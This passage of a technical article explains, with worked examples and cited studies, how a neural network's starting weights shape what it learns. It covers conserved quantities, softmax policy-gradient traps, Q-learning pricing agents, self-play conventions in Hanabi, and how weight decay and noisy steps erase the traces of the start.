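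A start at (2, 0) has a² − b² = 4. Training ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the only point with the same difference, ab = 1 and a positive. A balanced start with two equal positive weights has a² − b² = 0 and ends at (1, 1). Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the final value of a² + b² is √(D₀² + 4), where D₀ is the starting difference. This gives 4.47 for the first start and 2 for the second. The final weights therefore preserve a trace of the start, but both networks output x for every input x, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

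The conserved quantity comes from a symmetry. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) compares this to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, and describes similar conserved quantities between adjacent layers in larger networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, for example, each hidden unit has its own conserved quantity, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

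These balances hold for any training data, whereas the difference w₁ − w₂ in the two-weight model stayed fixed only because the training input had two equal entries. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that, in the linear and ReLU networks it analyses, gradient flow preserves no independent quantity across all datasets beyond the commonly reported balances. Any other trace of the starting weights must come from gaps in the particular training data.

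Exact conservation also requires gradient flow. Finite steps break it, and so does weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds that an idealised version of the adaptive optimiser Adam has no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks, unless each layer has only one weight.

### A quadratic network that ends near its start

A larger network can preserve even more information about its starting weights without any effect on the function it computes. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the average over the units. Rotating the student's hidden units into one another doesn't change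 this average, so a continuous family of weight settings can imitate the teacher perfectly.

Bocchi and colleagues prove that the student converges to the perfect solution closest to its starting weights. The starting overlaps between student and teacher units, which measure how well their weights line up, determine which solution that is. Suppose the student has two units, the teacher has one, and the starting overlaps are 0.01 and 0.02. Training enlarges both overlaps but keeps their ratio at 1 to 2. They end at about 0.63 and 1.26, because their squares must average 1 for the student to match the teacher.

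The student trains on a stream of fresh random examples, but in very high dimensions the randomness averages out, so the starting weights almost completely determine the final ones. In simulations with 10,000 inputs per example, six student units and three teacher units, the overlaps closely followed the theoretical curves. But all the perfect solutions compute the same function, so the starting weights predict only how the student's units divide up the computation.

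The proof assumes a very small learning rate, normally distributed inputs, a noiseless teacher with mutually orthogonal units, and at least as many student units as teacher units. Practical training rarely meets any of these conditions, except perhaps the last. The rule that training ends at the nearest solution also doesn't always hold. In the (ab − 1)² example, the fitting point closest to (2, 0) is about (2.11, 0.47), but gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49).

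### How the starting scale selects a function

The size of the starting weights can also decide which function a network learns, even if its starting output is zero. Woodworth and colleagues worked this out for a model that gives each input xᵢ a pair of weights, pᵢ and qᵢ. Its output is the sum of βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². Both weights in a pair start at the same value sᵢ, so every βᵢ starts at zero. With one training example, a squared-error loss and gradient flow, the trained model has

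βᵢ = 2sᵢ² sinh(cxᵢ)

where c is whatever number makes the model fit the example. The function sinh is nearly a straight line close to zero and grows exponentially further out. Large starting weights need only a small c, so the βᵢ end up nearly proportional to the inputs. Small starting weights need a large c, and the βᵢ with the largest input outgrows the rest. The reason is that each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so an early lead compounds.

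Suppose the training input is (2, 1) and the target is 2, so any model with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits. The table shows the trained model's output on a new input, (0, 1), calculated with the formula. This output equals β₂. In the middle column both pairs start at α, and in the last column the second pair starts at 2α.

| Starting scale α | Output on (0, 1), equal starts | Output on (0, 1), second pair twice as large |
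|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

All eight models fit the training example exactly and start from a zero output. The relative sizes of the starting weights strongly affect the output for the new input at large scales, but this effect disappears at small scales, where both columns approach zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove this pattern for any number of inputs and examples, as long as training reaches zero error. With equal starts, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, Σβᵢ², when the scale is very large, and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|βᵢ|, when it is very small. Making the starts unequal changes the large-scale solution but not the small-scale one.

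Starting with small weights can therefore make the result of training insensitive to the random draw. But the weights may have to be extremely small, and training is slow near zero because the gradients almost vanish there. Deeper versions of the model reach this small-scale behaviour more easily.

Woodworth and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to fill in a 10 by 10 table from 60 of its entries. Every row of the table was a multiple of the same row. With large starting weights, the network fitted the 60 known entries but left the other 40 at their random starting values. With small starting weights, it recovered the missing entries almost perfectly.

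Nonlinear networks show a similar transition. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, multiplying the He initialisation by different factors. All reached 100% training accuracy, but the test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. These runs used finite steps, random batches and cross-entropy loss, so the transition does not depend on the exact assumptions of the theory.

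In those experiments, standard He initialisation fell just outside the lazy regime, so ordinary networks may lie between the two extremes. According to the theory, the relative sizes of the starting weights can influence the learned function in that range, but there is no general formula for how much. The theory also takes the training data as given, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's actions help determine which data it learns from.

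## How a policy's own experience reinforces its starting preferences

A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from the actions its policy chooses, whereas a classifier trains on every example in its dataset, including the ones it gets wrong. The agent's starting weights can therefore influence what it learns by influencing its data. If the starting policy rarely takes a good action, the agent collects little evidence that the action is good, and meanwhile it keeps learning from the actions it already prefers.

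### Why a rare action improves slowly

The simplest case is a *bandit*, a single decision that the agent makes again and again, where each action a pays a reward r(a). A *softmax* policy stores one adjustable number θ(a) per action, its preference, and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b), where the sum runs over all actions b

The average reward is r̄ = Σ π(b)r(b). A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers each other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). The slope of the average reward with respect to θ(a) is therefore

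π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − Σ π(a)π(b)r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − r̄)

where the sum on the left leaves out a itself. The term r(a) − r̄, called the *advantage*, is positive for actions that pay more than average. But the slope also contains π(a), so a rare action's preference barely moves even if the action is excellent.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0, and the learning rate is 0.01. If the probability of choosing the better action starts at 0.01, it takes about 5,400 steps to reach 0.5. If it starts at 0.001, it takes about 50,600.

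### A start that leads to the second-best action

With three actions, the best one can lose ground to another that is merely good. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They compare two starting policies that both take the worst action 94% of the time and differ only in which of the other two actions is more likely. The formula above gives these slopes at the first step:

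| Starting probabilities (best, middle, worst) | Slope for best | Slope for middle | Slope for worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.042 | 0.007 | −0.050 |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.038 | −0.046 |

With a learning rate of 0.4, the first policy was close to the optimum after 100 steps. The second shifted towards the middle action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

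The slopes at a later point show why. Suppose the probabilities of the best, middle and worst actions have reached 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The average reward is then 0.861, and the middle action's reward is above this average because the agent still sometimes takes the worst action. The middle action's slope is 0.94 × 0.039 = 0.037, while the best action's slope is only 0.01 × 0.139 = 0.0014. The middle action's preference therefore rises 26 times as fast, and the best action becomes even rarer.

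The trap weakens as the agent takes the worst action less often. When the middle action dominates, the best action gains on it only if the best is more than four times as likely as the worst. This threshold is the difference between the middle and worst rewards divided by twice the difference between the best and middle rewards. If the middle action's reward were 0.99, the threshold would be about 45. The trap is therefore strongest when the two good actions have almost the same reward, which is also when it is hardest to detect from the agent's score.

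Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best action from every starting point in this setting. After t steps, the average reward is at most 1/(c²t) below the optimum, where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. The updates use exact gradients with no randomness, so the starting policy determines the policy at every later step. Its influence eventually disappears, but would still show in an agent that stopped training after 1,000 steps.

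### Traps that last much longer

A balanced start does not guarantee fast learning when an agent has to make a sequence of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three actions in each state, or situation. The starting policy gives every action the same probability, and the slopes are exact. If the task has S states and the learning rate is η, the policy still needs at least

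(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to come within 0.07 of the best possible value, averaged over states. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent.

The main states form a chain, and the time to learn each one is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. If one state took 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion, ignoring constants. The policy starts with no bad preference, so the delay comes from the learning process. Li and colleagues built the task to be as hard as possible, and they note that natural policy gradient, a related method that rescales each step, does not have this problem.

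Some policies never escape. The guarantee of Mei and colleagues assumes a separate preference for every action, but in a neural network the same weights affect many actions. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, studied a simple form of sharing. Their policy has two weights, and an action's preference is a weighted sum of its two features. In one example, the actions have these features:

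- best action: (8, 0), reward 12
- middle action: (2, 5), reward 8
- worst action: (2, 1), reward 4

Weights of (1.5, 1) reproduce all three rewards exactly, so the policy can represent the right ranking. Yet Lin and colleagues prove that from some starting weights the policy never converges to the best action, whatever the learning rate.

The features explain the failure. When the middle action dominates and the best is very rare, training mostly pushes the weights in the direction (0, 4), from the worst action's features towards the middle action's. Changing the weights by (0, 4) raises the middle preference by 20, the worst by 4 and the best by 0. The best action therefore loses probability faster than the worst, and it never reaches the point where it could recover. If each action had its own separate preference, a similar push would raise the middle preference by 1 and lower the worst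 by 1, so the worst action would lose probability faster than the best.

In another of their examples, the features are (8, 0), (4, 2) and (2, 0), and the rewards are 12, 8 and 3. The push away from the worst action is now in the direction (2, 2), which raises the preference for the best action by 16 and for the middle action by only 12. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate, the policy learns to choose the best action from every start. Whether a bad start has permanent effects can therefore depend on how the policy generalises between actions.

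### Changing the update to escape faster

A common remedy is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. The bonus keeps every action's probability above zero, and Mei and colleagues prove that it makes convergence much faster, but it also changes the policy that training converges to. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the optimal policy in the three-action example takes the best action about 73% of the time and the middle one about 27%. Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bonus partway through training. By then the best action is the most likely one, so the rest of training no longer depends on where it started.

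Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, instead change how much each action contributes to an update. They multiply an action's contribution by

σ(advantage × surprisal / temperature)

where the surprisal is −log π(a) and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Rare actions that pay less than average get a weight near 0. As the temperature approaches zero, the update drops every action with a negative advantage.

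At probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, dropping the worst action's contribution changes the slopes to 0.0010 for the best action and 0.0009 for the middle one. The best action now gains slightly, where before it was losing by a factor of 26. Mei and Osband prove that, in this zero-temperature limit, the policy leaves the neighbourhood of a bad action j, or the best action overtakes j, within a time of

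(4K / (Δε₀)) × log(π(j)/π(best))

Here K is the number of actions, Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and j, ε₀ is the starting probability of not taking j, and both probabilities in the logarithm are starting values. The best action's starting probability must also be at least ε₀/K. The logarithm grows slowly, but because of the factor 1/ε₀, a policy that starts out almost always taking j can still need a long time.

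The proofs assume exact gradients and separate preferences in each state. Mei and Osband give a counterexample with two equally likely states, where a single weight sets the probability of one action in both. The action pays +10 in one state and −100 in the other, so the policy should never take it. Ordinary policy gradient learns this, but the zero-temperature version discards the large negative signal and settles on taking the action with probability 1/11.

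Their experiment with a neural network was more favourable to the new update. They first trained the network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it by reinforcement learning for another 10,000. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error was higher the longer the network had trained on the wrong answer. With the new update, the length of that earlier training made little difference. Each condition had 100 runs, covering ten seeds and ten wrong digits. Because they changed the starting weights deliberately, the experiment is direct evidence that a strong initial preference can still affect an agent trained with ordinary policy gradient after substantial further training.

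### The first actions of practical agents

An agent that controls a body usually draws each action from a normal distribution whose centre and spread come from the policy. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the initial distribution had a surprisingly large effect on performance. It worked best when centred on zero with a fairly small spread. A standard deviation of 0.5 was best on four of the five bodies, where actions range from −1 to 1. Shrinking the policy's last-layer weights, as they recommend, helps keep the distribution centred on zero. The scale of the last layer mattered much less in the network that estimates future reward.

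Their scores average performance over all of training, so agents that learn quickly score higher. The gains may come largely from faster learning, and they do not show that agents with different initial distributions would end up behaving differently.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) describe a case where the starting policy affects the final behaviour. They gave PPO a task with one continuous action and two peaks in the reward, a lower one at +1 and the highest at −2. The policy started as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it settled on the lower peak. At the start, an action had a 24% chance of falling within 0.5 of the lower peak and a 6% chance of falling that close to the higher one, so most of the early evidence favoured moving the policy towards +1.

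Hsu and colleagues then used a beta distribution, which covers a fixed interval and can start almost uniform. PPO now found the higher peak. They warn that a uniform start would not help if the best peak were very narrow. They also explain that standard tests had failed to reveal the problem because most of the simulated bodies they examined have only one reward peak.

The loop can also amplify chance events unrelated to the starting weights. In another test by Hsu and colleagues, half of 100 actions gave no reward, almost all the others gave about 0.5, and one gave 1. PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of its runs. If the agent doesn't try the best action early, each update makes the mediocre ones more likely and the best one harder to find. A version of PPO that penalises large changes to the policy succeeded in all 20 runs. Hsu and colleagues attribute the failures to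 which actions the agent sampled, so the difference in outcomes between runs is not evidence that some starting weights were better than others.

### Starting estimates that encourage exploration

*Q-learning* agents do not adjust action probabilities directly. They store an estimate, or Q-value, of the long-run reward of each action in each state, and they mostly take the action with the highest one. For a single repeated decision, the update after taking an action is

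new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward − old Q)

Designers can use the starting Q-values to make an agent explore. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If both values start at 0 and the agent tries the worse action first, that action's value rises to 0.05 while the other stays at 0. The agent then never tries the better action.

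If both values start at 5, every reward is lower than predicted. An action's value therefore falls each time the agent takes it, and the agent switches whenever the other action's value is higher. The better action's value falls toward 1 but never below it, so the agent stops taking the worse action once that action's value drops below 1. These *optimistic initial values* lead the agent to the better action without random exploration.

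The agent chooses the better action, but its value table still contains an error that depends on its starting values. The worse action's value ends between 0.95 and 1, although its true value is 0.5, because the agent stops correcting the estimate once it no longer affects the choice.

### Pricing agents that stop at a high price

When several agents learn together, each one's actions also change the rewards of the others. Economists have studied this with simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning and often end up charging more than the competitive price. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses when the starting Q-values can cause these higher prices. Each firm has its own table of Q-values and sees the prices from the previous round. The firms choose prices partly at random for a fixed number of rounds, and from then on each charges the price with the highest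 Q-value.

Suppose that when exploration ends, every firm's table ranks the same high price first, both after the prices just charged and after a round in which all firms charged that high price. Suppose also that no other price has a Q-value above what the firm would earn by charging the high price forever. Then all firms charge it in every later round. Undercutting might be more profitable, but no firm tries it again, so no firm corrects its estimate of what undercutting would earn.

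Proposition 4 of the paper shows that a random starting table alone can produce this outcome. If the table favours the high price by a wide enough margin, no sequence of random price choices during exploration can reverse the ranking. The probability of such a table is greater than zero, but with two firms and two possible prices, the proven lower bound is less than 1 in 256.

The result also requires very little learning during exploration. The learning rates of all the exploration rounds must add up to less than 1/4, so a constant rate of 0.1 allows only two rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) cites a well-known simulation in which two firms took about 1.5 million rounds to settle on high prices. Proposition 4 proves that the starting table can decide the outcome, but it has little bearing on simulations with long exploration, which can bring Q-values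 into a common range from very different starts.

Chica and colleagues also consider firms whose Q-tables start at zero. If all firms happen to charge the high price throughout exploration, only the Q-values for that price rise, and the firms keep charging it. The same would happen with the competitive price. Every run starts with the same table, so the random choices during exploration determine the outcome.

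Starting values can matter more when agents have little time to adapt. Luo and colleagues matched pretrained pricing agents with new opponents for a limited number of rounds. Q-learning agents colluded less when the interaction was shorter and when their starting Q-values were pessimistic. They suggest interpreting pessimistic starting values as a prior belief that the other firm is unlikely to collude.

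### Partners that learn incompatible conventions

In *self-play*, all the players in a game train together, and each adapts to the others. Cooperative games often have several equally good conventions, like driving on the left or on the right, and separately trained teams may settle on different ones.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. In 30 self-play runs with different seeds, partners learned to choose the same lever that pays 1, but players from different runs failed to coordinate. If each run settles on one of the nine levers at random, players from two runs agree only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Choosing the 0.9 lever would be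 much safer, because it is the only one whose payoff differs from the rest.

The formula for the softmax slope shows how the starting preferences can determine which lever the players settle on. If both players use the same policy, the expected reward of a lever that pays 1 equals the probability that the partner chooses it. The most likely of the nine such levers is therefore also the most rewarding, and with exact slopes it remains the most likely of the nine. Hu and colleagues used exact slopes in this game, so the starting preferences appear to be the only difference between seeds.

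The effect is also large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to exchange hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents that averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners but only 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

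Those 12 agents combined four network designs with three seeds each, so they differed in more than the seed. A separate comparison varied only the seed. It used a published agent that the researchers had selected because it cooperated well with others. This agent scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents from other seeds.

Their remedy, *other-play*, relabels the card colours at random and differently for each player during training, so a convention that relies on a particular colour stops working. Separately trained agents playing together scored 15.32 with other-play, up from 2.52 without it, and 22.07 when they were also trained to predict which cards are playable.

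Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that a larger entropy bonus can be even more effective. They trained Hanabi agents with PPO, using four seeds per condition, or five in the five-player game. After training, each agent always took its most likely action. The low bonus was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

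| Players | Low bonus: own partners | Low bonus: other seeds | High bonus: own partners | High bonus: other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low bonus, the agents' scores with their own partners don't show how differently they play. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a similar drop among ten PPO agents trained with different seeds in a smaller version of Hanabi. A risk-averse training method reduced the drop.

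None of these Hanabi experiments isolates the effect of the starting weights, because the seed normally also changes the shuffled decks and the agents' exploration, and either could lead a team to one convention. An experiment could test the effect of the weights by training two teams from the same starting weights with different decks. If the starting weights determine the convention, these teams should cooperate better with each other than teams trained from different weights.

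Forkel and colleagues prove that if the entropy bonus is large enough, gradient flow leads to the same policy from every starting policy. The proof assumes separate preferences for every possible history of observations and actions. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to noisy steps of finite size, but they found a mistake in that part and now present the extension only as a conjecture.

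Removing the influence of the starting weights can also remove useful behaviour. In one test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They score +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send one of two signals, give up some points to show Bob the animal, or quit for a reward of 1. When showing the animal takes away 3 points, training with a large bonus leads to the best policy that needs no arbitrary convention, which is to show it and earn 7. When showing it takes away 8 points, it would still earn 2, which is more than quitting. But a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary signals also makes Bob's guesses unreliable during training, so Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from different seeds became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could no longer learn to play well.

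## When further training erases the starting point

Gradient flow can preserve traces of the starting weights indefinitely. Ordinary training takes finite steps, learns from random batches of data and often includes weight decay, and each of these can erase the traces. But this may happen slowly, and a network can fit all its training data long before the traces disappear.

### Starting weights of 25 different sizes

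Das and colleagues, who proved the result about a² + b² in the network abx, also trained 6,250 image classifiers to measure how long the size of the starting weights matters. Each classifier was a ResNet-9, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They drew each starting weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and varied σ from 0.1 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. He initialisation corresponds to σ = √2, or about 1.4.

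They combined these 25 scales with five batch sizes, ten seeds and five optimisers, which are the rules that turn gradients into steps:

- SGD (stochastic gradient descent) takes plain gradient steps, each computed from one random batch of examples.
- SGD with momentum also carries over part of its previous steps.
- Adam gives every weight its own step size, based on that weight's recent gradients.
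- AdamW is Adam with weight decay.
- Muon rescales the step for each layer as a whole.

All five started with a learning rate of 0.001, which fell gradually over 300 epochs.

They measured memory as a difference in test accuracy. From each run, they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images. They averaged the test accuracy over the ten seeds at each scale, then subtracted the lowest of the 25 averages from the highest.

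With SGD and batches of 128 images, the average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Yet the networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on their training images at every scale. The spread was only 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. The Adam runs used no weight decay, so weight decay can't explain their small spread.

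Longer training with SGD did not remove the spread. After 5,000 epochs it was still about 26 points with batches of 128. With batches of 16 it was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs. This test used only one seed and five scales, but seeds with the same scale usually differed by less than one point, so one seed is enough to show that a gap this large remained.

The gap did disappear under a standard, well-tuned recipe of 200 epochs of SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, and randomly shifted and flipped images. Das and colleagues tried only two scales with this recipe, σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, and with batches of 128 the average accuracy was 94.2% at both.

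### How weight decay removes what the data leave free

The two-weight model, whose one training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, shows why weight decay is so effective. The gradient alone changes both weights equally and leaves w₁ − w₂ at its starting value. Weight decay of strength λ also subtracts ηλ times each weight at every step, where η is the learning rate. The gradients cancel in the difference, which leaves

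new difference = (1 − ηλ) × old difference

After K steps, weight decay has shrunk the difference w₁ − w₂ to about e^(−ηλK) of its starting value. It also shrinks the sum w₁ + w₂, but the gradient pushes the sum back towards 1. The gradient does not restore the difference, because the difference does not affect the training output.

Suppose training starts at (1, −1) and takes 93,750 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. That is the number of steps in 300 epochs with 40,000 images and batches of 128, as in the ResNet experiment. The output on the new input (1, 0) depends on the weight decay:

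| Weight decay λ | Final w₁ − w₂ | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Training from (0, 0) gives an output of 0.50 in all three cases, to two decimal places. A weight decay of 0.005 therefore makes the two starts almost indistinguishable.

The conserved quantity a² − b² in the network abx shrinks in a similar way. Das and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow with weight decay, it is proportional to e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the step sizes so far. The exponent contains a 2 because the weights are squared. The same law holds for the corresponding quantities in linear networks of any depth.

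In the two-weight model, weight decay leaves only one best solution, and training reaches it from every start. This is not guaranteed in networks with hidden units. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the list of weights but not the outputs or the overall size of the weights, so weight decay penalises both versions equally.

### Three forgetting clocks

The number of epochs turned out to be a poor guide to how much of the starting scale a network had lost. Das and colleagues propose three other measures, or clocks, one for each process that removes it:

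- **Random finite steps:** the sum of the squared step sizes, divided by the batch size.
- **Weight decay:** λ times the sum of the step sizes.
- **Adaptive optimisers such as Adam:** the sum of the step sizes.

The network abx shows where the first clock comes from. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. One step of gradient descent replaces a with a − ηgb and b with b − ηga. When these are squared and subtracted, the terms proportional to η cancel, and

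new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

A small step therefore removes very little, and a network that fits all its data exactly has g = 0 and loses no more of its starting point. Random batches keep g fluctuating around zero as long as different batches push the weights in different directions. The average g² from this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the clock divides by the batch size.

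Adam gives a and b different step sizes, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel. When the learning rate η is 0.001, it is 1,000 times as large as η², so the balance a² − b² can change much faster, but it does not always shrink to zero. Das and colleagues started Adam at (1, 6) on the loss (ab − 1)², which gives a balance of −35. With exact gradients, the balance reached about −27 and then stalled because the gradient vanished. With random batches, it came close to zero.

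The first clock explains why training for 5,000 epochs had so little effect. For SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, 300 epochs give 93,750 × 0.001² / 128, or about 0.0007, and 5,000 epochs give only 0.012. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the clock run 100 times as fast. The table compares the clock with the spread in test accuracy for SGD without momentum or weight decay. The clock values ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, as do the calculations by Das and colleagues.

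| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as the clock value rises, but several rows come from a single seed, and the networks in the last row reached only about 91% training accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, reaching a clock value of 4.7 would take about 1.9 million epochs.

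Weight decay erases the starting weights much faster. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, raising the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.005 raised the value on the second clock from 0.94 to 4.7 and reduced the spread from 17.4 points to 0.9. The tuned recipe reaches about 3 on this clock, or about 31 after allowing for momentum, which makes the total effect of each gradient ten times larger.

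The clocks come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues use them to organise their results, not as a proven law for ResNets. They do not predict the exact spread: at a clock value of 0.94, 39% of a free difference between weights remains in the linear model, but 73% of the spread measured without weight decay remained in the ResNets.

### The scale and the individual draw

Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights, not the individual random draw. Their measure averages over seeds, which removes most of the effect of any particular draw. Comparing seeds would not isolate the effect of the draw either, because each seed fixed the order of the data as well as the starting weights.

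Test accuracy depended far more on the scale of the starting weights than on the seed. With SGD and batches of 128, accuracy had a spread of 26.5 points between scales, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.7 points at each of the five scales for which Das and colleagues list it.

The scale probably matters so much partly because these ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 25 hardly changes what the network computes, but it makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each SGD step changes the weights by only 1/625 as much relative to their size. Two draws of the starting weights with the same scale don't differ in this way.

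Networks with equal accuracy can also behave differently. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on more than 10% of the test images. The tuned recipe removed the effect of the scale on average accuracy, but different draws could still have produced networks that make different mistakes.

### Equal accuracy with different internal features

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, looked for such differences after a long period of identical training. Each experiment trained two small networks with identical starting weights on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. One trained on digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for another ten, while the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

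Mutlu compared the networks' internal features using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Reordering the units in a layer does not affect the alignment. The difference score is 1 minus the average alignment in two layers, so it is 0 when the features match perfectly.

In five pairs, the shared training lasted 50,000 updates, or about 128 passes through the data. The average accuracies were then 98.48% and 98.32%, with an average gap of 0.18 points within a pair. The networks still disagreed on 2.93% of the images. Each network was wrong on only about 1.6% of images, so if both figures cover the same images, 2.93% is close to the highest possible disagreement, and the two networks in a pair must have made mostly different mistakes.

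The average difference in internal features was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. With only five pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but the difference showed no sign of declining. It also appeared when both stages used all ten digits and one stage rotated them by 90 degrees, so it does not depend on learning separate sets of digits.

An earlier stage of training can also leave traces outside the weights. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2025) list several such places, including the running averages used in momentum and Adam. Mutlu cleared these averages before the shared training, so the later differences must have come from the weights.

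The two networks in each pair had the same random starting weights but different training histories, so the experiment tests the effect of training history. They started the shared stage with different weights, inherited from the earlier stages. Everything else in that stage was the same, so the result shows that the outcome depended on the inherited weights.

The difference is weaker evidence that the task order determined the outcome, because the experiment had no control pair with the same task order and a tiny change to one weight. Such a change might have grown into a difference of similar size. A separate test offers some evidence that the order itself mattered. Mutlu froze 20 pairs of networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained new linear classifiers on their features. The networks that had learned 0 to 4 first had an average advantage of 0.58 points with 50 labelled examples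 per digit, but only 0.09 points with 500.

These results are compatible with those of Das and colleagues, who also found that accuracy converged but did not compare internal features or individual predictions. Mutlu's networks trained without weight decay, one of the main processes that erase old differences. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would show whether the difference in features fades.

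Another possible cause is that some units stop learning, since a ReLU unit passes no gradient while its output is zero. When Mutlu replaced the ReLU units with a version that always passes some gradient, the difference in features after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and disagreement fell from 2.56% to 1.44%. The features became more alike in all five pairs, but the change was not statistically significant in standard tests.

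### When a run commits to a basin

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. A *basin* is a region of low loss surrounded by higher ground. To test whether two trained networks lie in the same basin, researchers mix their weights:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × first network + α × second network

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixed network moves along the straight line between the two original networks. The *barrier* is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers usually say the two networks share a basin.

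In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test in a shared-start experiment. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

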